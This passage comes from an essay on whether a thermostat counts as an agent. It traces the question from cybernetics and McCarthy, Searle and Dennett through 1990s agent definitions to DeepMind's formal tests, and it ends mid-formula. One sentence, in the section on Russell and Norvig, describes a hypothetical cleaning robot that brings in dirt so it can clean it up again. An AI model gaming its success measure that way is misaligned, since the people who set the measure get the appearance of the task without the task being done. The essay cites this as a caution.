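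AI and cybernetics still overlapped in people and ideas. Marvin Minsky, another of the organisers, told McCarthy that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had influenced him but Wiener had not. McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model of nerve cells as logical switches was central to cybernetics. A blog essay, *The Dartmouth Cut* (2026), lists Julian Bigelow, Wiener's partner on the anti-aircraft predictor, among those who attended. Samuel's program learned from its own results, as Wiener wanted machines to do. Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011) draws on unpublished archives and describes the relationships between the fields in the 1950s as complex.

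Funding then widened the gap. McCarthy gave much of the credit to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who argued around 1960 that the American military was building large command systems without paying for the science behind them. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, offered Licklider an office and a budget, and AI was one of the subjects he supported. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its researchers had first had to persuade committees of physicists and biologists. *The Dartmouth Cut* follows the historian Paul Edwards in stressing this funding, and treats the institutional and intellectual changes as inseparable. But they seem separable at least in the case of the name "artificial intelligence", which McCarthy chose in 1955, three years before ARPA existed. The split seems to have begun as an intellectual and personal choice by a few people, which institutions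 later turned into a boundary between fields.

The cyberneticist Paul Pangaro dates AI's dominance to 1960 through 1985. He says AI treated knowledge as something a machine can store and apply, whereas cybernetics treated intelligence as a feature of an interaction.

### Means-ends analysis

The other project with results at Dartmouth was a theorem-proving program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw. Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), dates from 1957 and shows how much of the older idea survived in the new field.

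GPS used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, then looked up and applied an action that tended to reduce that kind of difference. If the action was not yet possible, GPS made enabling it a new goal and applied the same procedure to that goal.

A small problem in logic shows the method at work. The program has to turn the first line into the second, using only the permitted rules of logic:

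R and (if not P, then Q)

(Q or P) and R

The first difference is that R is on the wrong side. One rule swaps the two halves of an "and", which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R". Now one left half has "if … then" where the other has "or". Another rule turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q". Only the order of P and Q is still wrong, and a last swap corrects it.

This closely resembles negative feedback. The goal is a setpoint, the difference is an error, and the program chooses each action to reduce the error. But the error in a thermostat or an autopilot is a number, and one formula converts it into a correction. In GPS the error is a description, and descriptions can differ in many ways that call for different actions, so the program needs a table that links each kind of difference to the actions that reduce it.

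GPS could also set itself subgoals. Newell and Simon's example was a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. He can cover the distance by car, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can reach the shop by telephone. Picking up the telephone brings the boy no closer to school, but it is the right step. A three-term controller could never produce such a step, because its output depends only on the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

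GPS searched through descriptions, so a mistake wasted only computing time. It could apply a rule, reach a dead end and go back to an earlier line without affecting anything outside the computer, whereas Ashby's homeostat had to try each new setting on its own magnets.

The program shows some intelligence, in the sense of solving problems by reasoning and planning. That does not make the goal any more its own, because a person typed it in, just as a person sets a thermostat. Planning also does not replace feedback. The program can follow a fixed plan because P and Q stay where it puts them. A helmsman who used open-loop control, working out every rudder movement in harbour and then following the list, would be blown off course by the first unexpected gust. McCarthy's low opinion of analog feedback therefore looks reasonable for a theorem prover, but much less so for anything that has to steer.

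### Three beliefs and a goal

Researchers who wrote programs to reason about the world soon needed those programs to reason about what people and other machines know. A program that plans a trip, for instance, has to work out what the travel agent and the airline's computer know. For this reason, McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, asked when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something, and he began with a very simple machine, the thermostat.

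He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair it. Ascription is most straightforward for devices such as thermostats, whose workings are known, but most useful for systems whose workings are mostly unknown.

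McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and in between leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the inner structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

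McCarthy did not think people could hand out beliefs as they liked. Formally, an ascription is a rule B(s, p), which states for every state s of the machine and every sentence p whether the machine in that state believes p. He then listed criteria for judging the whole rule:

- The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, and should be as consistent as possible.
- They should change in a reasonable way, for example in response to observation.
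- The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- The rule should ascribe no more beliefs than the behaviour requires.

By the last criterion, stones have no beliefs. Complexity does not decide whether something has them, since a car is more complex than a thermostat and McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car. The thermostat meets the criteria, though partly by default, because it does no reasoning that could go wrong. He conceded that nobody needs to talk of beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he insisted on doing so partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. He claimed the modest benefit that the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, however they measure temperature.

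A fault in McCarthy's own house gave him a better example. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Each false belief would have meant repairing a different part. But a valve had stuck, so a controller could not shut off the hot water. McCarthy remarked that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report its failures and adapt to them. The household adapted by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The heating system was physically capable of doing the same, but McCarthy wrote that it lacked "the knowledge or the will".

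### Searle's objection and the candle

The philosopher John Searle ridiculed McCarthy's thermostat in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which attacks the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His main argument imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese. The man follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has everything a program could give a computer and still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

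This argument does not apply to an ordinary thermostat, which runs no program. Searle wrote that he would assert, without argument, that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. He thought any theory that denied this was thereby refuted.

Searle did give some reasons for taking this as a starting point. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and nobody thinks "that hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs like these. Real beliefs also have what philosophers call a direction of fit. A belief is mistaken if it does not match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it. And if thermostats had beliefs, Searle argued, the mind would be everywhere, and AI could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

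The point about fit is less damaging than it sounds, because a thermostat has both directions of fit in a crude form. Its reading should match the room's temperature, and the room's temperature should match its setpoint. Searle could reply that each "should" expresses what the householder wants. He explained talk of doors that "know" when to open in the same way. Tools are extensions of our purposes, so we describe them metaphorically in mental terms. This is close to Jonas's view that a torpedo serves a purpose without having one.

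In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) pointed out that the complaint about minds being everywhere rests on a misreading. Searle had taken him to say that telephones, adding machines and light switches have beliefs. McCarthy replied that we can usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it, which is sometimes true of thermostats. Suppose somebody tells a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child knows nothing about metal strips or switches but knows what it is to fool someone, and so can correctly predict what will happen.

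This is a good answer to the charge that talk of a thermostat's beliefs is empty. The sentence carries information and covers a case in which the thermostat goes wrong. But this doesn't answer Searle's main complaint, since a metaphor can also carry information. For example, an electrician's remark that lightning "wants" the shortest way to the ground is a metaphor, but it may help somebody protect a pump.

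McCarthy also compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need numbers if every set had one member or none, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse. The comparison explains why someone building a general theory of belief would want to include thermostats. However, 0 is a number because it obeys the rules of arithmetic, and Searle disputed that McCarthy's criteria are all the rules that belief has to obey.

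### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a view very close to McCarthy's, but he based it on prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the heat. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively by this last method is a believer in the fullest sense.

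This could include everything. Dennett gave the example of the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. He answered that the strategy gains nothing here, because everyone already knew that it would and chose its beliefs to fit.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict people particle by particle. They would understand us as completely as engineers understand thermostats, so our beliefs might seem to exist only for observers who are bad at physics. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market. Martians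 who saw only the particular movements would not know what those movements had in common. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

Dennett placed the thermostat at the bottom of the scale. He was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, then noticed that even this credited it with too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It has only a state that represents something as too much this or too much that. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a pump. The state is about a room only because somebody connected the device to a heat sensor and a boiler.

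Dennett then improved the thermostat step by step. He gave it an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He let it choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives the thermostat's internal states more causes and more uses, and makes the device harder to move to another job. If someone did move it, it would detect the change and adjust. Eventually its states could be about practically only one thing, and then we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett found no "magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a person, only very large differences of degree.

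### What the dispute establishes about agency

Having beliefs is different from being an agent. McCarthy suggested that a program might ascribe a passive kind of knowledge to books. A railway timetable, similarly, could be said to know when the trains leave, but it doesn't act on that knowledge. McCarthy also sketched definitions of intention and free action that are directly relevant to the thermostat, though neither Searle nor Dennett took them up. Under these definitions, a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. An action is free if it results from a belief of the form "I should do X now" and would not have happened if that belief had been "I shouldn't do X now".

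His thermostat meets neither definition. All three of its beliefs concern the room, and none concerns what it will do, could do or should do. On McCarthy's own account, then, it believes things, has a goal and behaves in a way that serves the goal, but it intends nothing. That is agency only in the thinnest sense. (The philosopher D. M. Armstrong, whom he cites, would have put some cybernetics back into the definition. Armstrong thought that intention needs an element of servomechanism, a commitment to getting the thing done one way or another.)

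Searle shows that a convenient description does not prove a machine acts for goals of its own, but he offers no way to tell from a machine's behavior whether it does. One reply to him proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and legs, so that its symbols would connect to the world. Searle answered that the man from the Chinese room could sit inside the robot and handle the camera's signals without knowing what they were, and that such a robot has no mental states and moves only because of its wiring and program. For Searle, then, a feedback loop with the world makes no difference. The machine would need causal powers like those of a brain, and he left open which materials could have them. He may be right, but on his view an engineer cannot learn about agency by comparing what two controllers do.

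Dennett's strategy begins by treating the system as a rational agent, so it attributes agency, belief and desire together and in the same degree. This gives engineers plenty to compare. The strategy is weakest for the simplest systems. The intentional stance and the design stance both predict a thermostat's behavior correctly, and Dennett does not say firmly enough why we should prefer the design stance.

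Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gave a reason. He proposed that attributing beliefs and wants is legitimate only when it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common, which he called the unity condition. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement covers everything it does, so adding that it wants food explains nothing more. Now suppose an animal seeks food by many different movements, in many situations that share no single smell or sight. The situations are united only by the fact that the animal can do something to get food, or that they look to it like situations where it can, and the movements only by their tendency to get it food. Saying that the animal wants food captures a pattern that no simple trigger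 would explain.

A thermostat fails this test, since one rule about the temperature of its sensor covers all its behaviour. The rule also covers McCarthy's candle, because the child could have predicted just as much by learning that the furnace goes off when this part gets hot. Jonathan Bennett was clear that the condition is a matter of degree and applies to animals and artefacts alike, so it does not rule out machines in advance, as Searle's appeal to our tools tends to do. He proposed it as a test for thoughts and wants, but it serves better as a test for agency, because it depends on the variety of ways in which a system pursues one result. The heating system in McCarthy's house could only signal the valve to close, but one that responded to a stuck valve by stopping the pump, then shutting down the furnace, then telephoning a plumber would begin to pass.

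## Definitions of an agent in the 1990s

Until the mid to late 1980s, AI researchers rarely tried to build whole agents, and most worked on one part of intelligence at a time, such as planning or proving theorems. By the mid-1990s, they were writing widely about agents. In *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the new field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) described "an intense flowering of interest" and quoted a consultancy's forecast that the industry would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000. They also repeated computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" was for the rest of AI.

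### Robots, cooperating programs and software assistants

Part of the interest came from robotics. A robot modeled on the General Problem Solver would use its sensors to update a description of the room, search for a plan and carry it out. Rodney Brooks at MIT thought this approach too slow and fragile for a changing world, and from the mid-1980s he built robots that acted without a central plan. His subsumption architecture divides the control system into layers. Each layer connects sensors to actions and does one job, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. A higher layer can override a lower one.

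One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, roamed MIT's offices collecting empty drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, regardless of what had brought the hand there, and no part of Herbert contained a plan to find a can and then grasp it. Walter's tortoises had also worked without a plan or a map. Robots like Brooks's brought some of cybernetics back into AI because they depended on continuous feedback from their surroundings.

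Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, noticed that the old and new approaches support opposite intuitions about autonomy. In classical AI, a machine seems less autonomous the more its surroundings determine what it does. To people who built robots like Herbert, a machine that follows a preset internal plan seemed like a puppet. A thermostat is not very autonomous by the first intuition but fairly autonomous by the second. Boden thought the two intuitions could be reconciled.

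Distributed AI was another source of the term "agent". Its researchers split a problem among several programs, each with its own information. Air-traffic control was a common example. Each program had to decide for itself what to do and what to tell the others, so "agent" was a natural name for it.

Email and the early web then created a demand for software assistants. Wooldridge and Jennings imagined one that sorts a researcher's email by importance, detects that a conference has accepted her paper, and starts looking into travel without being asked. A "softbot", or software robot, ran entirely inside a computer. Its sensors were commands such as the one that lists a directory's files, and its effectors were commands that move or compress files. But ordinary programs also read and move files, so agent researchers repeatedly had to explain how their programs were different.

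### Russell and Norvig's ladder

Russell and Norvig (1995) gave the broadest definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of what became the standard AI textbook. They count as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Their examples include an oil refinery's controller, which reads temperatures and pressures and opens and closes valves. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of teaching slides based on their book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

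Russell and Norvig's definition includes even a clock, as a "degenerate agent" that perceives nothing. A later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, adds that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Russell and Norvig meant the concept as a tool for analysing systems, and said that it does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. On this view, whether to call a thermostat an agent depends on whether doing so helps to analyse it.

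They describe an agent's policy as a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. In principle, anyone could write this function out as a table. For chess the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, so the interesting problem is to find a compact program that does the same job. They ranked such programs by what they take into account. Their own example is an automated taxi, but a house's heating shows the steps more simply:

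- A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to what it senses now. An ordinary thermostat turns the heat on below one temperature and off above another.
- A reflex agent with internal state also keeps track of what it cannot sense at the moment. A heating controller might estimate how warm the walls are, although its only thermometer measures the air.
- A goal-based agent predicts what its possible actions would lead to and picks one that achieves its goal. The controller might work out that it must start at five o'clock for the house to be warm at seven.
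- A utility-based agent can also weigh outcomes against each other, such as a slightly cooler house against a smaller fuel bill.
- A learning agent improves its own program. If the house was still cold at seven, the controller would revise its estimate of how fast the rooms warm up.

The 1995 chapter describes four classes of agent. Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024) shows that the 2003 edition added learning agents as a fifth.

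A thermostat is a reflex agent, the simplest kind in Russell and Norvig's classification, but it doesn't quite fit their description. They wrote that a reflex agent's rules work for only one destination, and that someone must replace them all to send it anywhere else. Yet a householder can give a thermostat a new goal by turning the dial, without changing its rules. It is still a reflex agent because it only compares the present temperature with the setpoint, whereas a goal-based agent predicts the results of different actions and compares them. Dubberly Design Office's diagrams place the whole decision process of Russell and Norvig's agents inside the comparator of a thermostat loop, which helps show the similarity but hides this difference.

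Russell and Norvig also defined autonomy strictly, calling a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Their example of a failure is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A thermostat connected by mistake to an air conditioner would similarly keep cooling a cold room.

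On their account, the goal need not be inside the agent. It is a standard of success that an outside observer applies, which lets them avoid the question of whose purpose a machine has. They recognized that setting the standard was risky. A clever cleaning robot judged by how much dirt it picks up will bring in dirt every morning and clean it up again. Wiener had made the same point with his war-game machine.

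### Wooldridge and Jennings's two notions

The weak notion of agency in Wooldridge and Jennings's survey requires four properties. An agent has autonomy, meaning it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning it interacts with other agents through some kind of communication language. It also has reactivity, meaning it responds in good time to changes around it, and pro-activeness, meaning it sometimes takes the initiative.

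A thermostat is autonomous in this sense and reactive. But it has no language, and it never takes the initiative, because it acts only after the temperature has changed. By this test, it is not an agent even in the weak sense. The language requirement makes sense for cooperating software but is odd as a general condition, since a solitary octopus would probably fail it and few people doubt that an octopus acts.

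The strong notion adds that people think of the system, or build it, in terms of mental concepts such as belief, intention and obligation. A thermostat meets this requirement most easily, since McCarthy had already described one with three beliefs and a goal. Wooldridge and Jennings recognized this problem, and quoted McCarthy followed by a warning from the AI researcher Yoav Shoham. Shoham wrote that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, but that this "does not buy us anything" because we already understand switches. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This excludes the switch and the thermostat, for much the same reason as Jonathan Bennett's unity condition does.

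Wooldridge's later textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defined an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. It used the other three properties of the weak notion to define an intelligent agent. "Any control system can be viewed as an agent", Wooldridge wrote, and his first example was a thermostat. He added that nobody is used to thinking of thermostats as agents, and certainly not as intelligent ones. This definition is better than the earlier one because it allows a device to be an agent without any intelligence.

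Wooldridge thought the hard part of building an intelligent agent was balancing reactivity with the pursuit of goals. It is easy to write a program that follows a procedure towards a goal or one that responds to every event, but harder to write one that sticks to a plan long enough to finish it and drops the plan if it becomes pointless. He compared the two kinds of failure to managers who cling to doomed projects and managers who keep switching projects. A thermostat does not have this problem because it does not make plans.

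### Franklin and Graesser's "own agenda"

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions of an agent and repeatedly asked whether a payroll program would qualify under each. They thought a definition should exclude such a program. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later.

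The payroll program fails because the cheques it prints don't normally affect its next input, and because it does nothing between runs. The condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later describes a feedback loop, so a heater on a timer also fails, while a thermostat passes. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, writing, "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." They also held that a system is an agent only relative to an environment, so a thermostat stored in a drawer is not an agent, and nor is a robot in the dark if its only sensors are cameras.

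Franklin and Graesser count an agenda as a system's "own" even if a designer built it in, so the word means only that the system contains the agenda. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, tried to explain why that is enough. When a hammer drives a nail or a payroll program prints cheques, the person using the tool is the one who acts. But a thermostat itself acts, according to Franklin, and has a single built-in drive to keep the temperature within a range. The difference seems to be that a thermostat works without anyone wielding it, even while the householder is asleep. This is a real difference, though Jonas would have replied that the warm room still matters only to the householder.

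The 1996 paper lists "goal-oriented" among the properties that every agent has, and explains the term as not simply acting in response to the environment. But simply acting in response to the environment is a fair description of what a thermostat does, so either the thermostat is not an agent or being goal-oriented requires less than the explanation suggests.

### Smithers on self-regulation

Most of these definitions use "autonomous" loosely. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo observe that in engineering the study of autonomous systems amounts to building robots, and they cite a 1992 paper by the roboticist Tim Smithers as an example of this broad usage. In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* (1997), Smithers set a stricter standard, arguing that robots would have to be "self-law making, not just self-regulating" to count as autonomous. A self-regulating system follows a law, such as holding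 a room at 20°C, while an autonomous system also makes the law it follows.

A thermostat is clearly only self-regulating, since its manufacturer chose the rule it follows and its owner sets the target temperature. Ashby's homeostat is harder to classify, because it found its own settings but did not choose the limit they had to satisfy. Applying Smithers's distinction therefore also requires deciding whether a system's law includes its goal or only the means of reaching it.

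Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, drew on biology instead and tied a system's intelligence to whether its behaviour helps to maintain the system. A thermostat does not meet this criterion, because keeping a room warm does not help to maintain the thermostat.

| Definition | Main requirement | Is a thermostat an agent? | Source of the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
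| Russell and Norvig | Someone can view it as perceiving and acting | Yes, a simple reflex agent | Teaching slides based on their book |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Autonomy, social ability, reactivity, pro-activeness | No | Inferred from the four properties |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong notion | The same, plus a description in mental terms | No | Inferred, as above |
| Wooldridge | Autonomous action to meet design objectives | Yes, but not an intelligent one | His own example |
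| Franklin and Graesser | Its own agenda, and actions that affect later sensing | Yes, at the low extreme | Their own example |
| Smithers | Making its own laws (for autonomy) | Not an autonomous one | Inferred from the distinction |

The broad definition of an agent has survived best in textbooks. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of a current textbook, still classifies a thermostat as an agent, with preferences built in by its designer.

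### Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs

While others argued over definitions, Nils Nilsson of Stanford worked on the practical problem of combining goals with quick reactions. In ordinary programming, a program that calls another has to wait until the called program finishes. This is a problem for a robot because the called program may run into circumstances it wasn't designed for. An electrical circuit, however, responds to its inputs continuously. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), Nilsson proposed giving programs this property. "Teleo" refers to the goal and "reactive" to the changing world.

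A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules, with the goal at the top. The robot continuously checks every condition and performs the action that belongs to the first true one. It stops that action the moment a different condition becomes the first true one. Nilsson's program for going to a place has three rules:

1. If you are at the place, do nothing.
2. If you are facing the place, move forward.
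3. Otherwise, rotate.

If someone pushes the robot sideways, the second condition becomes false and the robot starts to rotate. If someone carries it to its destination, it stops. A thermostat that only heats needs just two rules: do nothing if the room is warm enough, and otherwise heat.

An action can also be a call to another program or to the same one. Nilsson wrote a second program to get the robot round obstacles. If the path to the destination is clear, the program uses the three rules above. If not, it calls itself with a new destination to one side of the obstacle. The detour is a subgoal like those the General Problem Solver could set itself, but here feedback continues at every level. If someone removes the obstacle, the robot drops the detour and heads straight for its goal. Neither a three-term controller nor a fixed plan could both set a subgoal and drop it when conditions change.

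Nilsson showed that a robot running such a program always reaches its goal if each action normally brings about some condition higher up the list, at least one condition is always true, and its sensing and actions are free of errors. It will usually get there despite a few errors. The program can fail if an action consistently has the wrong effect, just as an autopilot fails if its rudder works backwards. If a faulty motor drove the robot backwards whenever it tried to move forward, it would stay facing the place, the second condition would stay true, and the robot would retreat indefinitely.

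Nilsson called his robots' behaviour homeostatic. Simulated robots built a structure out of bars, rested while it was complete, and went back to work if anything disturbed it. If another robot had done part of the job, they carried on from there. A real robot with 16 sonar and 16 infrared sensors followed walls and corridors even when people tried to confuse it. The programs were so robust that they often worked fairly well despite mistakes in them, which made the mistakes hard to find.

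Nilsson's method requires extra computation because the robot constantly checks conditions that are irrelevant to its situation. He recommended it for the middle layer of a three-layer system, with ordinary servo control below it and a layer that sets the goals above. His programs therefore give a robot more ways to reach a goal than a thermostat has, but they don't let it choose the goal.

### Van Gelder's governor and Bechtel's reply

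In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's steam engine governor to question the idea that thinking is computation. He asked the reader to imagine a computational governor for the same engine. It would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and repeat. According to Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition*, van Gelder thought that a device with any one of four features would normally have the others: representation, computation, operation in repeated steps, and a division into parts that each do a subtask.

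Watt's governor does the job without any such steps. Its arms obey an equation from ordinary mechanics:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the arms' angle from the vertical shaft, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing between the engine and the shaft, l the length of the arms, g gravity and r friction. The first term represents the effect that swings the arms outwards, the second the pull of gravity and the third the friction that slows them. The angle also sets the valve, which changes the engine's speed, so the angle and the speed continuously affect each other.

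Van Gelder concluded that nothing in the governor is a representation, which he defined as something that stands in for a state of affairs and so lets the system behave appropriately towards it. The angle of the arms is the obvious candidate because it correlates with the engine's speed. Once the arms have settled, cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), so arms half a metre long hang at about 44° if the shaft turns 50 times a minute and at about 54° if it turns 55 times. But van Gelder held that a correlation is not enough for representation, and this one holds only once the arms have settled, which takes time if the engine suddenly speeds up. He also thought the equations explain the governor completely without calling anything in it a representation.

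Van Gelder suggested that cognition might be more like a centrifugal governor than a digital computer, with brain, body and surroundings all influencing each other at once. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he summarized the idea as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and presented it as an open empirical hypothesis. This caution was wise, because the governor shows that a task that seems to require calculation may not, but gives no evidence about how people perform any task.

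The philosopher of science William Bechtel accepted much of the dynamical approach, but in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) he argued that its advocates were wrong to think they had done without representations. He held that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. The valve has to respond to that speed, but it is connected to the arms, so it can respond only to their angle. The angle therefore meets van Gelder's own definition of a representation.

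The delay is a weak objection to Bechtel, because representations can be out of date. A thermometer just carried in from the snow gives a false reading for a minute, but it is still a reading of the temperature. Likewise, if the engine jumps from 50 to 55 turns a minute, the arms briefly leave the valve where it should be for 50. Van Gelder's other argument is stronger, since the equations predict all of this without using the idea of representation. But they don't explain why Watt put the arms there, which was to give the valve something that varies with speed.

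Bechtel seems to have the better argument, but if he is right, representation is a poor test of agency, because even a centrifugal governor passes it. The governor's arms can represent the engine's speed only while the engine is turning them. Russell and Norvig's taxi has a harder task, because before it changes lanes it has to take account of a car that it saw in the mirror a moment ago but can no longer see.

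## Formal tests that separate agents from controllers

Definitions of agents from the 1990s relied on phrases such as "its own agenda", and two people could accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a thermostat met it. Since 2018, several groups of researchers, many of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, have tried to replace such phrases with a calculation or an experiment.

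### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records what goes into a system and what it does at each step, and then compares two kinds of explanation for the record. A device follows a rule that links each input to an action. An agent has a goal and usually takes the action that best serves it. For each kind, the observer averages over all the rules or goals under consideration to find how probable the recorded actions would have been. If neither kind has a head start, Bayes' rule gives

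probability of an agent = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability of the recorded actions under the goals, and D is the average under the rules. An explanation that could fit anything does badly, because it spreads its probability over many records that never happened.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's rule could depend only on the triangle's last move and the square in front of it, which allowed 4²⁴ different rules. An agent's only possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, or turned each time it met a wall, the calculation classified it as a device with near certainty. It classified the triangle as an agent when it went straight to a balloon, and also when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because even reaching the balloon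 was hard. Neither explanation suited a triangle that moved at random, but the formula allows only those two, and it gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

Orseau and colleagues discussed the thermostat only informally, placing it "on the knife edge" because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Applying their formulas for the grid to a thermostat shows how much the result depends on the number of goals the observer considers. Suppose a thermostat has met ten cold readings and ten warm ones and has switched correctly every time. Under the device explanation, the observer has to learn its response to cold and its response to warmth separately. Each set of responses has a probability of 1/11, so D is 1/121. The correct goal gives the whole record a probability of 1/21, but the observer has to divide the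 prior probability among all the goals considered. With six goals, only one of which fits, G is about 1/126 and the thermostat has a 49% chance of being an agent. An observer who considered only the correct goal would get 85%, and one who considered twenty goals would get 22%.

More evidence does not settle the matter either. After a hundred readings of each kind, the figure for six goals rises to 89%, but only because the device explanation requires learning two habits and the agent explanation requires learning one. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows, which is why they call their definition of agency relative.

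The calculation does not depend on whether a system plans. One part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, picks a move directly from the position on the board without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think there is a strong case for describing it as an agent, even though it only reacts.

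### Rewiring the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that the 2018 calculation could mistake an accident for an agent, because it uses only a system's actual behaviour. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so behaves as if it wanted to stop the water. It proposes instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would not adapt if someone fitted a wider pipe.

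"Discovering Agents" presents a mouse on ice as an example of an agent. The mouse can choose to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way with probability 0.75, the two probabilities of getting the cheese would swap, and a mouse that knew this would choose left.

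To find agents, an experimenter changes one such fact at a time, holds the others fixed and checks whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes too. Further experiments separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the slipperiness of the ice, which would show that its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure identifies every decision and every goal correctly, provided, among other things, that agents know about each change and always respond in the best way. The procedure can fail when two agents share a goal. In their example of a person and a robot assistant, it assigns all the decisions to one agent.

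For the thermostat, they imagined that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold. The altered heater makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it on. Nothing that happens in the room can change the thermostat's rule, so it is not an agent on this definition.

A slightly better controller would adapt. It could keep a number b, its estimate of how many degrees a minute of heating adds compared with a minute without, and run the heater only when

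b × (setpoint − temperature) > 0

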